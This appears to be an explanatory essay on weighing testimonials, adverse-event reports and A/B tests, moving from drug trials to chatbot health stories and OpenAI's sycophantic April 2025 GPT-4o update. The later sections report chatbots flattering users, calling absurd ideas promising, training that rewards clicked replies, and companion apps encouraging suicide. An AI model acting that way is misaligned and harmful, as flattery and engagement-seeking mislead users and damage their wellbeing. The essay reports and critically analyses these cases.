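Assessors use checklists to try to judge individual reports consistently. The best known is the Naranjo scale, which the pharmacologist Claudio Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. Its ten questions give a total between −4 and 13. Assessors rate the drug as a definite cause if the total is 9 or more, probable if it is 5 to 8, possible if it is 1 to 4, and doubtful if it is lower.

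Suppose a woman gets a rash a week after she starts a drug. The assessor gives 2 points because the rash followed the drug, 1 because it cleared when she stopped, 1 because a doctor saw it and 1 because conclusive reports of the same reaction already exist. She also had a virus that could explain the rash, so the assessor subtracts 1. The total is 4, which makes the drug a "possible" cause. If tests had ruled out the virus and every other cause, the assessor would have added 2 points instead of subtracting 1, and the total of 7 would have made the drug a "probable" cause. If she then took the drug again and the rash returned, 2 more points would bring the total to 9, or "definite".

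The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains the WHO's global database of reports, use a scheme in which assessors sort cases into certain, probable, possible and unlikely without assigning points. Two further categories cover reports that lack the necessary information. "Possible" means that the timing fits but that an illness or another drug could also have caused the event.

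The Naranjo scale gives 1 point if a reaction improves after the drug is stopped and 2 points if it returns when the patient takes the drug again. A fatal reaction cannot earn these three points, which is a form of survivorship bias in the scoring. A death may therefore score low because so little can be observed afterwards.

### Two treatments that seemed to work

Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, drugs such as encainide and flecainide could suppress the extra beats, and doctors could see this effect on a heart recording. They prescribed the drugs in the hope of preventing deaths. A 500-patient pilot study was too small to show any effect on deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

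The full trial, known as CAST, enrolled patients who had had a heart attack in the previous two years and whose extra beats one of the drugs had already suppressed. Investigators randomly assigned 755 of them to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs and 26 on the placebo had died, NEJM Journal Watch reported. At the placebo group's death rate, about 26 of the 755 patients on the drugs would have died, so the drugs caused roughly 37 additional deaths. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early.

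The other 692 patients on the drugs could truthfully have said that a drug had steadied their heartbeat and that they were alive. Their doctors would have had trouble noticing anything wrong. At the trial's death rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would lose an average of between one and two on the drugs and slightly fewer than one without them. The doctor could not have told from an individual death whether a drug had caused it, because sudden death was what the doctor was trying to prevent. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* examines the account of the philosopher Bennett Holman, who sees the earlier confidence in these drugs as an instance of massive sponsorship bias by their manufacturers.

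CAST may even have understated the drugs' harm, because patients who died during the first, unrandomised course never entered the comparison. The investigators next tested a third drug, moricizine, and randomised patients from the first dose. Within two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

A trial can also mislead when people apply its results to patients it did not include. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors did this with CAST when they extended its result from patients with a recent heart attack to patients with many other kinds of heart disease.

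Hormone therapy for menopause failed a trial even though the earlier evidence for it was much stronger than testimonials. The Nurses' Health Study followed tens of thousands of American nurses with questionnaires every two years. In 1991 its researchers reported that the risk of major coronary disease was a little over half as high in women currently taking oestrogen as in women who had never taken it. The study had a denominator and a comparison group, but the women themselves had chosen whether to take hormones.

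The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. The investigators stopped this trial in 2002, after an average follow-up of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. By then, 164 of the 8,506 women on hormones had developed coronary disease, compared with 122 of the 8,102 on placebo. For every 10,000 women who took the hormones for a year, there were about 7 more cases of coronary disease, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers than on placebo, but 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures.

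Hormone therapy relieves hot flushes, which a woman can notice within weeks, but she cannot feel her risk of a stroke rise by 8 in 10,000. Her testimonial could be accurate about everything she noticed and still omit that risk. The average study participant was 63, and doctors still disagree about how the balance of benefits and risks differs for women who begin treatment near menopause.

Part of the nurses' result arose because women who took hormones tended to be healthier and better off to begin with. Survivorship bias also contributed. The additional heart disease in the trial occurred disproportionately in the first year, and a study that compares current users with others can miss women who start, fall ill and stop between two questionnaires. When the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data from when each woman started treatment, as a trial would, most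 of the apparent protection disappeared.

### Reports for harm, comparisons for benefit

A few patient reports can start an investigation into whether a drug does harm, but favorable reports alone, however many there are, will not get a drug approved. This difference can look unfair to manufacturers, but there are three main reasons for it.

Trial designers can name a benefit in advance and test for it, but nobody knew to look for calciphylaxis. Many harms are also too rare for trials to detect. If a drug seriously injures one person in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74 per cent chance of including no cases. A mistaken safety signal leads to an investigation, while a mistaken belief in a benefit can lead doctors to give a useless or deadly drug to thousands of people.

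The third reason holds only while people treat a signal as a reason to investigate. MacKrill and colleagues cite research linking negative news about statins, which lower cholesterol, to patients stopping the drugs and, in Denmark, to a later increase in heart attacks and cardiac deaths. A regulator that banned products based on reports alone would cause similar harm, and no reporting system would record it. Regulators need comparisons to conclude that a product does more harm than good, just as a manufacturer needs them to claim the opposite.

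### Cars and medical devices

Car safety has an example of each error. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, collects complaints from drivers and uses them to decide which defects to investigate. In 2007 one of its officials proposed an investigation into airbags that failed to inflate in Chevrolet Cobalts and a sister model, citing 29 complaints and four fatal crashes. A panel compared the cars with similar ones, saw no clear trend and decided against an investigation. In 2014 General Motors began recalling millions of cars because the ignition switch could slip and cut power to the airbags. The company's compensation fund accepted 124 death claims.

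Publicity caused the opposite problem for Toyota. Complaints about cars accelerating by themselves multiplied after a fatal crash in 2009 received national coverage. Trapped floor mats and sticking pedals were real defects that explained some cases. Many people suspected the electronics, but the government asked NASA engineers to investigate, and they found no electronic fault that could account for the reports.

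Medical devices have one advantage over drugs in that the suspect device often survives. The MHRA tells people not to throw away or repair a device involved in an incident, so that investigators or the manufacturer can examine it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Unlike a tablet of flecainide, whose contents stay the same from year to year, a chatbot can change between a conversation and the complaint about it. If a user talks to one version in April, the developer replaces it in May, and the user's sister complains in June, anyone who tests the current product will be testing the wrong one. The developer would need to record which version and settings produced each conversation and keep the old version, just as hospitals keep the faulty device. It could then do what no drug company can, which is to send the same messages to the old version a thousand times and count how often it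 gives a dangerous reply. This would show how the model behaves, but not how a person would respond.

Open-ended use is harder to evaluate. CAST could test a drug for one purpose in one kind of patient and count deaths. People use the same chatbot to plan meals, write code and decide whether to leave a husband, and it may help with the first two and do damage with the third. A single trial or a single rate of harm per user would therefore mean little. The proportional reporting ratio might still be useful, because a developer could compare versions. If 6 per cent of complaints about a new version mentioned sleeplessness, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, the difference would be worth investigating. As with drugs, a newspaper story about chatbots and sleep could distort the comparison.

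Drug reporting also relies on clinicians. Patients and the public sent in only 23 per cent of Yellow Card reports in 2022, excluding those about Covid vaccines. A doctor who reports a reaction has often examined the patient and considered other causes. Most complaints about chatbots reach the developer without such an examination, and a doctor who treats a user in crisis may never ask about chatbots. But a complaint can come with a transcript, which is a far more detailed record of exposure than a patient's memory of which pills she took.

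The biggest difference is that an AI developer can measure how much its product is used, while CDC usually doesn't know how many people have received a given vaccine. A chatbot company can count the accounts that used a version, including those of people who never complained, and see how many hours they used it and whether it was late at night. It therefore has many of the denominators that drug regulators lack and need to turn reports into rates.

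But usage records show how people used a chatbot, and mostly not what happened to them afterward. CDC follows up signals in a separate system, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which connects vaccination records to medical records. A developer has only the equivalent of the vaccination records, while hospitals and coroners hold much of the outcome data. Even linking the two completely would leave the problem that misled the researchers who studied the nurses. People who talk to a chatbot for five hours a day differ from those who use it for recipes, and they may have been lonelier or more ill before they started. If they fare worse, the chatbot may be harming them, or people who were already doing badly may be using it more.

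## Thank-you letters and "it saved my life" stories

A woman whose mother had coughed for a year and a half wrote on X that ChatGPT had found the cause after leading hospitals failed to. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Saved My Mom* (2025) reported that the post went viral. Many health testimonials follow the same course. Someone has a frightening problem, doctors or relatives miss it or play it down, a chatbot identifies it, and a hospital confirms the diagnosis in time. Developers publicize these stories. OpenAI publishes some on its website, its chief executive Sam Altman shared one with more than a million readers, and the founder of the companion app Replika used others to promote her product.

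### Message counts and success stories

*AI as a Healthcare Ally*, a January 2026 report from OpenAI, presents its stories alongside very large usage figures. More than 5 per cent of all ChatGPT messages concern healthcare. Of more than 800 million regular users, one in four asks about it each week, and more than 40 million people ask every day. Americans send nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance. Another 580,000 or so a week come from "hospital deserts", defined by OpenAI as places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital.

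These figures measure demand. Someone who asks about a rash ten times because the first nine answers were useless adds ten messages to the total. Seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours (8am to 5pm), but a clinic open only on weekdays is shut for 73 per cent of the week, so conversations spread evenly over day and night would give almost the same result. OpenAI presents the figure as a sign that people need information when clinics are shut. Since people sleep through many of the closed hours, there probably is some extra use in the evenings and at weekends, though much less than "seven in ten" suggests.

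The report profiles seven people. One used ChatGPT to help her mother through an emergency, and another used it to fight his insurer. The other five are a rural doctor, an immunologist, a biotech founder, a neuroscientist and the director of a teaching project. Things go well for all seven. The introduction credits ChatGPT with supporting patients and providers "for better health outcomes", but the report contains no measure of users' health and no case in which the advice was wrong or came too late. The closest it comes to an outcome is a survey in which 72 per cent of doctors called AI tools helpful for diagnosis, which is an opinion about AI tools in general.

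The best medical evidence in the report is about the drug dupilumab. The immunologist, Oral Alpan, had a patient who had reacted severely to traces of wheat for two decades. After the patient started taking dupilumab for eczema, an accidental exposure caused no reaction, and neither did a supervised test with almost 50 grams of wheat protein. The symptoms returned when an insurance problem interrupted the drug and cleared when the patient restarted it. Alpan's team then found seven more patients whose food allergies had improved on dupilumab. The Naranjo scale gives points for this kind of recurrence, and the report has no similar evidence for ChatGPT. Rich Kaplan, who has a rare clotting disease, won his insurance appeal with a literature review that ChatGPT had helped him write. The reader cannot tell how many people lost an appeal with a similar review, or would have won without one.

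### Two emergencies

The daughter in the report is Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco. Her mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision, and the family attributed it to fatigue. Santoso typed the symptoms into ChatGPT, which warned of a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and a possible stroke. Her mother measured her own blood pressure, found that the reading supported the warning, and went to hospital. She has since recovered 95 per cent of the vision in the affected eye.

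The blood pressure reading and the hospital stay strongly support the advice. OpenAI adds that a doctor in Indonesia confirmed the guidance on preventing another episode. The report does not give the hospital's diagnosis, though, or any doctor's view on whether she would have lost the eye had she arrived later. The family had already settled on a harmless explanation, which is some evidence that she would have arrived later without the chatbot. On the other hand, sudden loss of vision is a textbook warning sign of stroke, and a worried daughter without a chatbot would probably have learned this by searching the web or phoning a doctor.

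OpenAI's *How ChatGPT helped Jason Aten recognize a medical emergency* (2026) describes a second case in more detail. Aten, a journalist in Michigan, says, "ChatGPT saved my life." He was tired and short of breath for months in early 2025 and assumed it was flu. In late May he coughed up reddish sputum, and his wife, a nurse, urged him to take it seriously. Web searches gave him only generic results, so he entered all his symptoms into ChatGPT, which listed heart failure among several serious possibilities and told him to see a doctor right away. The doctor's first few tests came back negative, but an ultrasound then showed that his heart was pumping out about 25 per cent of its blood with each beat, less than half the healthy share. Aten started medication, and a later scan showed that his heart function had mostly recovered.

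There is no reason to doubt the diagnosis or the recovery, but it is harder to judge how much credit ChatGPT deserves. Aten's wife, a nurse, had already told him to act, and without ChatGPT he might have listened to her that weekend, a month later, or never. The doctor also kept testing after the first results came back negative, and much of the remaining credit presumably belongs to the medication. Aten's claim may be exactly right if he knows that he ignores his wife's advice but would follow a chatbot's, though the article gives no way to check.

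It also leaves out everyone else who described similar symptoms. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot about months of tiredness and breathlessness, and 20 of them have heart failure. One chatbot sends all 1,000 to a doctor. It can earn up to 20 letters like Aten's, while 980 people go through tests they did not need. Another chatbot tells all 1,000 that they have a lingering virus. It can earn up to 980 letters from people it spared needless worry, while the 20 with heart failure grow sicker. Both developers receive thanks, though their chatbots gave opposite advice and neither distinguished sick people from healthy ones. Trials of medical advice avoid this problem by scoring the answers given to everyone.

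Sometimes a chatbot both helps and harms the same person. The headline of Stuff's *An AI chatbot saved my life* continues "but then almost killed me". Its author, ill for two weeks with what seemed to be flu, consulted two chatbots and concluded that AI can push a patient towards the doctor or down "a very wrong path". A letter sent to a developer after the good advice but before the bad would have contained only praise.

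### A heart attack that never happened

In the most widely shared story of this kind, a Reddit user described working at 2am with a tight chest, dizziness and nausea, and asking ChatGPT about the symptoms out of curiosity. The chatbot urged immediate medical attention. At the emergency room, doctors found the early stages of a heart attack and said that another hour's delay could have changed everything. In *ChatGPT Saves Reddit User from Heart Attack, Highlighting AI’s Healthcare Potential*, Landes presented the case as a demonstration of AI as a first line of defence in emergencies.

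The user then admitted to telling ChatGPT to write that kind of story for Reddit, and posted proof. BGR's *The Fake Story Of How ChatGPT Saved Someone's Life* had also originally presented the story as true, and now includes the admission above the original text.

Unlike most real letters, the invented version includes a doctor who says what would have happened otherwise, but it gives no name, hospital or test result that a reporter could have checked. Aten's account gives his name and an ejection fraction, so it is much better supported. Still, the hoax shows that producing a moving account now takes little effort, whereas earlier writers of fake testimonials had to think up the details themselves.

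### The dog vaccine

Altman's best-known endorsement of such a story concerned Rosie, a rescue dog in Sydney with mast cell cancer that chemotherapy and surgery had failed to stop. *An Australian tech entrepreneur used AI to help create the first-ever bespoke* (Ma, 2026) describes how ChatGPT suggested immunotherapy to Rosie's owner, the AI consultant Paul Conyngham, and pointed him to a genomics centre at the University of New South Wales. Conyngham had the DNA of Rosie's tumour and healthy tissue sequenced and used several AI systems to design a personalised mRNA vaccine, which the university produced. He says the cancer shrank by about 75 per cent.

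On 27 March 2026 Altman wrote on X that his "coolest meeting" of the week had been with Conyngham. In the post, which ACS's *Australian uses AI to design cancer vaccine for his dog* reproduces, he said Conyngham had used ChatGPT and other models to create a vaccine protocol "to save his dog Rosie". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, called the case "a glimpse of the future". The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Science VP Kevin Weil hype AI-assisted dog cancer* (2026) pointed out that neither man mentioned there was no evidence the vaccine had worked.

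Rosie had also been receiving a PD-1 inhibitor, a conventional drug that exposes cancer cells to the immune system. Egan Peltan, a chemical biologist who co-founded a biotech company, argued that its effect could not be separated from the vaccine's. The Decoder considers the drug the likelier explanation. Even then, the chatbots would have contributed, since Conyngham says one of them suggested the PD-1 drug too. Peltan replies that people could have done all of it without ChatGPT. Conyngham is a better witness on this last point than on the vaccine, because he knows what he understood before he started asking and what he managed afterwards, but he could not see which treatment was shrinking the tumour.

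His descriptions have varied. On Australian television he said he had "developed a cure", according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer*, although Rosie still had cancer. In August, announcing Gamgee, a company that makes such vaccines for dogs, he wrote that "Chemo and immunotherapy failed" before the vaccine, as quoted in PYMNTS's *One Dog’s Cancer Vaccine Just Became a Real Company* (2026). Peltan's explanation would be weaker if the PD-1 drug had already failed by itself, but that earlier failure is hard to reconcile with reports that Rosie received the drug and the vaccine together.

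Six days later, Gamgee reported in a press release, *Launching with a $4 million Seed round led by Founders Fund* (2026), that Rosie had gone into remission but that her cancer had returned after a later operation. The phrase "her story may have ended" suggests that she has died. The relapse doesn't prove the vaccine useless, because the vaccine may have extended her life by months. But it does show how much the impression a story gives depends on when it is told, since Altman's readers read about Rosie in March, while she was doing well. Gamgee is now treating other dogs in a study, but the scientist quoted in the release says its purpose is to test whether vets can deliver the vaccines safely and consistently, which would leave open whether the vaccines work.

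Rosie's case could not show whether a personalised cancer vaccine works, but a trial has since shown that one does in people with melanoma. After surgery for high-risk melanoma, patients received either an immunotherapy drug or the same drug plus a vaccine made from their own tumour. The vaccine cut the risk of recurrence or death by 42 per cent, according to the University of Sydney's *World-first personalised therapeutic cancer vaccine cuts risk of melanoma recurrence* (2026). Weil's enthusiasm for personalised medicine therefore looks better founded than it did in March, although the trial tested a different vaccine in a different species.

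The trial also lets us estimate how far patients' gratitude can mislead. *These Melanoma Patients Got a Vaccine Made for Their Own Tumors* (Cara, 2026) reports in its headline that 82 per cent of the vaccinated patients were free of cancer after two years. If the vaccine lowered the risk by 42 per cent throughout, about 71 per cent of patients on the drug alone would also have been free of cancer. Out of every 100 vaccinated patients, 82 could credit the vaccine with keeping them well, but it would have made the difference for about 11 of them. Most of their testimonials would be sincere but mistaken, even though the vaccine is very good.

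### When the praise was the warning

Unlike the products in these cases, such as heart drugs, a chatbot can persuade its users to think more highly of it, and ChatGPT appears to have done so in early 2025.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a burst of strange emails in March 2025. The writers described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They said it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Anyone sorting the mail into praise and complaints would have counted these emails as praise.

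Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said the emails had alerted the company to "this new behaviour we hadn't seen before". A series of updates had made the chatbot more of a friend and confidant. It told users their ideas were brilliant and offered to help them talk to spirits or build a force-field vest. This fault is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users instead of serving their interests.

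Users who are being flattered have trouble noticing it. Someone whose chatbot tells him every evening that he is a genius may sincerely report that it is the first to understand him. His letter accurately describes how he feels, but he feels that way because the chatbot is sycophantic. By Bayes' rule, such letters are evidence of a malfunction, because they are more likely if the product is malfunctioning than if it is sound. For example, if a sound version would prompt ten emails a month about cosmic revelations and a sycophantic version would prompt a hundred, then getting a hundred in a month is a reason to worry, however warm their tone.

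OpenAI had few other ways of finding out. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The emails arrived in March 2025, before the public outcry over the flattering update that April. Altman was right to treat them as a safety signal because of what they described, and he did not need to know how many users were affected to do so.

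### Thirty students and Replika

Researchers have also gathered "it saved my life" accounts by survey, which gives them a rough denominator. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, an AI companion app. Thirty of them, or 3 per cent, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that it had almost certainly been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

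The researchers ran the survey in late 2021. They emailed invitations to people picked at random from a list of app users and gave a $20 gift card to those who completed the questions, which took 40 to 60 minutes. Participants had to be students aged at least 18 who had used Replika for more than a month. Ninety per cent were lonely by a standard scale. The researchers sorted the answers to the 13 open-ended questions into themes.

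Random selection from a list protects against some bias, but only among the people on the list who reply. Students who had died could not reply, and anyone who had tried Replika for a week, felt worse and deleted it did not qualify. Maples and colleagues give no response rate, so a reader can't judge how unusual the 1,006 respondents were. The sample doesn't justify applying the 3 per cent figure to all of Replika's almost 25 million users and concluding that it stopped about 750,000 people from attempting suicide.

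The researchers also sorted the answers in a way that favoured good news. They defined four levels of outcome, all of them benefits: companionship, therapeutic support, changes in the person's life, and the prevention of suicide. They defined no such levels for harm, and put the negative comments, including one from a student who felt dependent on Replika for their mental health, in a short separate passage. They did check whether Replika replaced human company. Among the 976 other students, 23 per cent said it had stimulated their human relationships, 8 per cent said it had displaced them, and the rest reported neither.

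Even if all thirty were right that the app saved them, it isn't clear which part of it did. Clinical psychologists had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges, and Replika immediately referred users to a crisis line when they typed words suggesting suicidal thoughts. Some of the thirty may owe their lives to a person who answered that line but, as in Rosie's case, only one of two simultaneous treatments got the credit.

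Maples and colleagues write that, because of selection bias, their findings need further study before anyone draws conclusions about whether such apps work. Replika's promotion of the study was less careful. According to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?*, Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, talked about the study on podcasts to promote the app and emphasized the suicide finding. She announced a new AI mental health coach the same month the study was published. A post that seemed to come from the company called the paper "Replika's first Stanford study".

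The same article contains most of the public criticism. A user had posted Replika's invitation to the survey, which described "an amazing study about humans and artificial intelligence", wording likely to attract people who already liked the app. The lead author also ran an educational AI company. The funding came from a Stanford seed grant, not from Replika, according to the *Author Correction* that Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) issued a month after publication.

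404 Media also found users who had fared worse. Some had posted screenshots of their Replikas encouraging suicide. One user said the app had really helped with their depression until their companion told them it had dreamed of raping them. In 2023 Replika abruptly cut off erotic role-play, and so many users were distraught that moderators of its Reddit forum posted crisis hotlines. By the time the study appeared in January 2024, Replika had changed a great deal since the thirty students described it. The harm reports also can't show how common these experiences were, since a reporter who searches a forum for the word "suicide" will find the worst things that happened there but not how often they happened.

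### What the letter writers may know

None of this justifies telling a survivor that she is wrong. A student who had decided how and when to kill herself, then changed her mind while talking to a chatbot, was the only witness to that change. She may know that earlier crises had not lifted by themselves, or that there was nobody she would have called, which an outsider can't learn from a table of averages. With hundreds of millions of users, chatbots have very likely kept at least one person alive.

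Many benefits probably also stay hidden. Maples and colleagues cite research finding that students often hide suicidal thoughts for fear of stigma, and that people disclose more when they can answer anonymously. Someone who has told only a chatbot is unlikely to sign a public letter about it. The thirty students mentioned suicide unprompted, so a direct question might have turned up more cases. Only seven of the thirty reported feeling depressed, which suggests that answers to open questions left out a good deal.

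A prevented death leaves no coroner's report, no grounds for a lawsuit and little for a reporter to investigate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. They were right to investigate what had gone wrong, but a newspaper that spent as long looking for people whom ChatGPT had talked out of a crisis might have found 50 of those as well. News outlets do report rescues that are dramatic enough, as the invented heart attack shows.

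But stigma also hides harm. A man who spent three weeks believing he had broken mathematics may be too embarrassed to tell his wife, let alone OpenAI, and a family may keep the circumstances of a suicide private.

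## Ratings, repeat use and protests from current users

Very few users write to a developer, but many more press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and nearly all leave a record of whether they came back. Because these records cover far more people and a company can compare them between versions of a chatbot, it relies on them heavily when deciding which version to release.

### From a click to a training signal

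Before OpenAI launches a new version of a model, it runs an A/B test, in which users randomly get one of two versions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Tracking use was once controversial inside OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

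OpenAI treats these returns as evidence of benefit. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says it watches whether people come back because that "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". It also says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Both statements can be true, since a satisfied user may make many short visits, but OpenAI could then read either a rise or a fall in someone's use as good news. Usage records alone can't show which reading is right or why an account becomes inactive.

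Clicks can also change the product. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a score called a reward signal, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the scores depend partly on users' clicks, training pushes the model toward answers that get clicked.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart from users. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies get one. The researchers then used the model's predictions as a reward signal for training the chatbot, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test, the version that gave most weight to hearts received 28 per cent more of them, but the scores for helpfulness and safety fell. A rise from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent would still leave more than 99.8 per cent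 of replies without a heart. Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and too much training on hearts produced a chatbot that kept writing "Bye! Sending Love!"

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with repeat use. When the share of a new user's replies that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. But hearts and repeat use both measure how much people like a chatbot, so the correlation would hold just as well for one that people enjoyed but that did them no good.

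The other team, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), found similar problems with thumbs-up clicks. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained on their clicks favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. Users also clicked thumbs-up at goodbyes, where flattery is common. The team decided against using clicks directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, and used them only to help rank candidate replies for the training data. The more recent *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours over different time spans, which makes it easier to notice when a model is exploiting one of them.

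### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. For an April 2025 update, OpenAI changed how the model used memory, gave it fresher data and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

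The engineers built many candidates and tested the best few on users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company calls a vibe check and said that it felt off.

Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The testers had only their impressions to weigh against good numbers, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

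OpenAI launched HH "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation), and on Monday it began a full rollback.

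These complaints were self-selected and had no denominator, but within days they exposed a fault that a randomised test had missed. They could do this because they included the replies, so anyone could read the answer about the cereal cafe and see what was wrong with it, much as Altman could with the strange emails he received in March. It probably also helped that users could compare replies. Those in the A/B test saw only their own conversations, but the praise became much harder to believe once people were posting the same praise for absurd ideas.

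OpenAI rolled hundreds of millions of people back only as far as GG, a version from late March whose responses it described as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. But Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", which implied that GG was sycophantic too.

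### A fair comparison of the wrong thing

Users were assigned to HH at random, so the two groups should have been alike in every other way, and self-selection is not to blame for the HH decision. Suppose 10,000 people get the old version and 10,000 get the new one, and the next day 6,000 of the first group return and 6,200 of the second. The new version very probably caused the difference, but the company can't tell whether the extra 200 people came back for better answers or for more praise.

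The test's weakness was the outcome OpenAI measured. Repeating it with a million users would only have shown more precisely that people liked HH. With the same random assignment, OpenAI could have counted flattering replies to measure sycophancy, or asked users a month later how the advice had turned out to get evidence of benefit.

An A/B test also only compares one version with another. If both flatter users equally, the test will show no difference, however much they flatter. This matters when the older version is like GG.

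A separate problem is that ratings and totals of active users leave out people who have stopped using the product. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot, and 60 would give it 9 out of 10 while 40 would give it 4. The average is 7. If the 40 leave, the average among current users rises to 9, although the chatbot is no better for anyone. A company that tracks its ratings monthly could mistake this rise for progress.

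A randomised test can avoid that error, because the company knows whom it assigned to each version and can count those who disappeared. The company loses this advantage if it looks only at the people who stayed. Nie and colleagues report two measures of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week when people used the product. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used it at all that week. Suppose half the users chat for 10 minutes a week and half for 60, so that depth is 35 minutes. If a new version drives away all the light users and changes nothing for the rest, depth rises to 60 minutes, an apparent gain of 71 per cent.

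Breadth would fall in that case, which is a good reason to report both breadth and depth. In Meta's tests, seven of the eight versions launched to the public raised both, by as much as 8.8 per cent for breadth and 19.4 per cent for depth. People used the later versions more, but the tests did not measure whether this was good for them.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI said it would also test for sycophancy before launches, block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good, and announce small updates and their known limitations.

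OpenAI did introduce the sycophancy test. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. A model is likely to do well on a score it was trained on, so the A/B test is more informative. In a random sample of replies from that test, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. The HH test had lacked this kind of measure. Because OpenAI drew the replies at random, the result did not depend on which users chose to click.

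The promise to block launches is harder to check, because a version that OpenAI blocked would never appear in its release notes and outsiders can't count how often this happens. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* do record that in June 2025 it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, within a week because automated monitoring had found more replies with flagged content, but that update had already launched.

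OpenAI now announces small changes. In March 2026, it said it had reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". It reports limitations less consistently. A June 2025 note on voice mode lists some, but the five notes on tone and style published between January and May 2026 list none.

OpenAI has shown the least progress on its promise about long-term satisfaction. In August 2025 it said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but it gave no measure or results. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, telling staff that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

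A target for daily users doesn't prove that OpenAI trained its models to be habit-forming, and some of its changes probably worked against engagement. The company added reminders to take a break, cut phrases that invite another message, and told its models not to encourage emotional reliance. It also began testing for this, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

### GPT-4o withdrawn, restored and retired

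On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. Other users had lost a tool they relied on for work. Three days after the launch, Altman said GPT-4o would return, and it did, but only for paying customers.

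In April, vocal users complained that GPT-4o was too flattering. In August, after OpenAI removed the model, vocal users demanded it back. OpenAI did what they asked within days both times. Users as a whole may not have changed their minds, because each change drew complaints from the people who disliked it.

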